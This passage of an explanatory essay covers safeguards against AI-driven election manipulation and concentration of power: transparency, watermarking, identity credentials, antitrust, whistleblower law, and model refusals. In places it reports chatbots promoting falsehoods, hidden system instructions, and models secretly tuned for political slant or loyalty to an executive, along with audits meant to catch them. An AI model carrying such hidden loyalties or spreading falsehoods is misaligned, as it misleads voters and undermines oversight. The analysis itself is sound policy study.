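In the same experiments, a later conversation that corrected the falsehoods reversed the new beliefs. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the falsehoods, and the newer GPT-5.2 mostly refused to try. But the company that owns a chatbot decides whether to give it that instruction and whether to train it to refuse.

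In 2026 the leading companies mostly made choices that helped voters. The six chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests rejected every false claim about rigged machines and illegal voters. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, also found that no model endorsed more than 4% of misleading election claims, though Meta's Muse Spark gave vague answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%. But researchers and experts cited by CyberScoop think chatbots are not reliable enough to be a voter's main source of election information.

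The chatbots' sources could become a weakness. ISD found that they cited mostly government sources when asked ordinary election questions. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says the current administration has spread false information about elections. A chatbot that relied on federal websites could repeat it without anyone at the AI company intending it. American states run their own elections, so a chatbot can often use information from state election offices instead. Meta's Muse Spark was the only model that tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns. ISD found no clear link between the sources a model cited and its accuracy.

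### Published instructions and independent audits

A company can publish its chatbot's system prompt so that outsiders can see what the company tells the chatbot to do. xAI has published Grok's prompts since the South Africa episode, and Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. Auditors can also ask a chatbot the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes.

European law goes further than American law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to their data. But the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so its rules fit feeds and search results better than private conversations with chatbots.

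A published prompt may not contain everything the model receives, as Grok's hidden extra instructions showed. A slant from training doesn't appear in the prompt, and a summary of training data would be unlikely to reveal state propaganda that other websites had copied.

Transparency can also help a government pressure AI companies. The "anti woke AI" order lets companies that sell models to US agencies meet part of its requirements by disclosing their system prompts. Voters can learn from those prompts, but officials can also use them to demand changes.

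### Marking media and warning users

There are two main ways to mark media. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, using the industry standard Content Credentials, for example. AI companies can also put visible labels or hidden watermarks on what their models produce.

Signed records could reduce the liar's dividend. In the earlier example, a voter who thought an innocent politician had a 40% chance of facing a damning fake raised her belief in a politician's guilt from 30% to only 46% after seeing a video. If a signature convinced her that this chance was 5%, her belief would rise to 87%.

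The EU's AI Act requires companies to make synthetic media detectable and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. American law is patchier. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters, according to *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law banned unsolicited robocalls with AI voices. But in August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds.

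People can remove the marks that identify AI-generated content, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. If voters came to expect a signature on authentic recordings, they might also distrust genuine evidence without one. An official who secretly films the governor taking a bribe might remove the signature from the file to protect herself, and the governor could then cite its absence to cast doubt on the video.

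Labels also do little to protect people from AI persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policies on which few people have firm views, and the label made no difference. In Ballot and colleagues' trial on COVID-19 theories, however, the chatbot was nearly twice as effective when participants thought it was human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no such difference in an earlier trial on general conspiracy theories. If the newer result holds, labels could weaken true corrections along with false claims.

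Explicit warnings seem to work better. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings cut the effect of AI persuasion by about 48%, without measurably lowering general trust in AI. An owner who wanted to persuade users would have no reason to show them a warning, so schools, newspapers or regulators would have to provide it.

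### Proving that an account is a person

Websites could stop crowds of fake accounts by asking each user to prove that she is a person. She would prove her identity once to a trusted issuer and receive a digital credential. A website could then use the credential to check that she had not already opened an account, without learning her name.

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues credentials to people who let it scan their irises. EU law requires every member state to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 but does not require social media users to prove they are people.

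Credentials would have blocked many of the millions of automated comments that the FCC received about net neutrality in 2017. But people can sell or lend their credentials, or use AI to write their own comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that officials often treat a well-written comment as a sign that the sender cares and knows something about the issue. If everyone uses AI, officials can't rely on that sign even when every sender is a real person.

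The issuer would also have great power. If it kept records of who held each credential, a government could demand those records and identify anonymous critics. The issuer could shut someone out of public debate by refusing them a credential.

### Spreading ownership and access

Antitrust law can stop a company from using its dominance in one market to take over another. In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with rivals, but he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Two months later, another judge rejected the government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta.

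These cases are slow. The government sued Google in October 2020, nearly five years before that ruling. At the current rate, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would grow almost a hundredfold in that time. And even after a breakup, the separate companies could still want the same thing, such as lighter regulation.

Public computing capacity would let universities, newspapers and civic groups run AI models without renting from a large cloud company. In the United States, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource has offered computing capacity to researchers since 2024, but technology companies donated much of it. In 2025 California set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, which the state would still have to fund. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States too, so that no single government could switch them all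 off.

The profile also recommends giving as many people as possible access to the best models when that is safe, and otherwise having companies share them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. Companies largely decide for themselves who gets access, and some already use models they have not released publicly. Open-weight models are a few months behind, which limits the companies' advantage, but even that gap could matter if AI began to improve itself quickly.

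### Protecting people who speak up

Employees can report a hidden slant or a secret contract that outsiders may be unable to detect. xAI itself provided the explanation of its South Africa episode, and a worker who knew more would have had to risk her job to contradict it.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI bars developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally. From August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of the AI Act.

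Both laws focus on dangers other than political manipulation. California defines a catastrophic risk in terms of mass deaths or at least a billion dollars of damage. Tuning a chatbot to favour a candidate would probably fall outside that definition, so an engineer who revealed that her company had done it might not be protected. Whistleblower protection would also do less at a company that had replaced most of its staff with AI, because few people would be left to report wrongdoing.

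### Contracts with governments

A contract can limit how a government uses a model, or what a company can change once officials depend on it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much these terms matter and how easily an administration can punish a company for insisting on them. Judge Lin's ruling gives companies some protection against retaliation, but it doesn't determine which limits agencies should accept.

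The limits a company sets on its AI can also be undemocratic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when an agency buys a model, the values its developer built in can replace decisions that elected officials should make. A welfare office's software might explain some benefits readily and discourage people from claiming others, though no legislature voted for that. They recommend that agencies keep records of how they reach decisions and buy from several suppliers.

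A government that uses several AI suppliers makes it harder for one company to dictate terms to it. But this also weakens a company that refuses a dangerous request, because officials can turn to a competitor. Legal limits would bind every supplier, and courts could enforce them if someone learned of a violation.

### Models that refuse

If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, the models could refuse unlawful orders. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's published rules also prohibit using its models to erode participation in civic life.

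Companies can train models to refuse, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on conspiracy theories suggests. But companies set these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so a special version for an army might follow different rules. Someone with the weights of an open model can also train it further to remove its refusals.

80,000 Hours suggests having people test whether a company's written rules would stop its models from helping with a power grab, and checking the models for secret loyalties. It also suggests training AI to follow the law. That would help against a plotter who wants to cancel an election, but it would help less against a ruler who has changed the law first. A model that treats any challenge to a government as suspicious would also protect whoever is already in charge, and the Oversight Board's tests of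 political flyers gave some reason to worry about this.

### Restraining companies without empowering governments

Many of these safeguards transfer power as well as limit it. People who fear technology billionaires may want a strong regulator, but letting the president appoint its head may worry people who fear him.

| Measure | Whom it restrains | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before a model's release | AI companies | Officials who want to block a chatbot that criticises them |
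| Company limits on government use | Officials | Executives whom voters cannot remove |
| Antitrust cases | Dominant companies | An administration that sues its critics and spares its friends |
| Open release of models | Companies and governments | Anyone who wants to use a dangerous ability |

China shows how approval before release can turn into censorship. But without any public authority over companies, citizens would have to trust the people who run them.

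*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the separation of powers to the problem. It treats the people, the state, companies and certain advanced AI systems as four actors, and proposes that each have ways to check the others. It would also divide authority among several levels of government. Treating AI as a separate actor carries a risk, because an owner could blame the system for a decision the owner had shaped. But authority can be divided without treating AI as an actor, and a state attorney general, a federal court and an independent auditor are harder to capture together than a single AI regulator.

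Some research has found that regulation mostly applies to AI systems only once companies are selling or running them. By then, a company has already chosen the training data and the values it wants a model to have. Earlier oversight could catch a slant before it reached the public, but it would also give officials more chances to add their own.

### Would a single project be safer?

Releasing AI models openly makes it harder for one company or government to control what people read, but it also makes dangerous abilities available to more people. 80,000 Hours gives bioweapons as an example. A developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to help people make them, but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

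Concentrating AI in one project might reduce some dangers. A project without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety to finish first. If only one actor had the most dangerous abilities, fewer people could misuse them. If a single country held all the power, there would be no other great power to fight.

Hadshar takes these arguments seriously in her profile but thinks it is unclear whether concentration would make AI safer on balance. Regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same risks without a monopoly. A race to become the only project could also make all the competitors more reckless, because second place would be worth nothing.

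A single AI project would be much worse for accountability than several competing ones. Competing labs have reasons to expose one another's failures, and a journalist who distrusts one model can use another. A monopoly run in secret would remove both checks, and voters would have to trust its managers' account of how safe it was.

Some safeguards can both make AI safer and help keep power distributed. Audits that look for hidden aims in a model can catch both a model that developed them by accident and one that an executive secretly made loyal to himself.

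### How safeguards could backfire

Hadshar warns that even talking about power grabs could make them more likely. Detailed accounts of how a small group could take control might prompt someone to try it. People who would gain from concentrated power might organise against the safeguards. And if everyone believed their rivals were about to seize power, some might try to do it first.

She therefore recommends less hostile language and safeguards that would be hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits. She also advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now rather than work on it directly. That caution makes sense for detailed plans of a coup, but it poorly suits campaigns for public-records and whistleblower laws, which need broad public support to pass.

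Some critics think her list of remedies omits the best one, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until people know how to use it well. They see the ban as a stopgap that would give elections and courts time to catch up, and nobody would have to decide which company or government deserved to control such a system.

A government that enforced a ban would gain power over every AI company, because its inspectors would have to monitor large data centres and perhaps the code that runs in them. Countries that didn't join the ban could continue developing AI. A ban on future systems would also leave today's in place, including the facial recognition that Chinese cities use and the chatbots that a few companies control.
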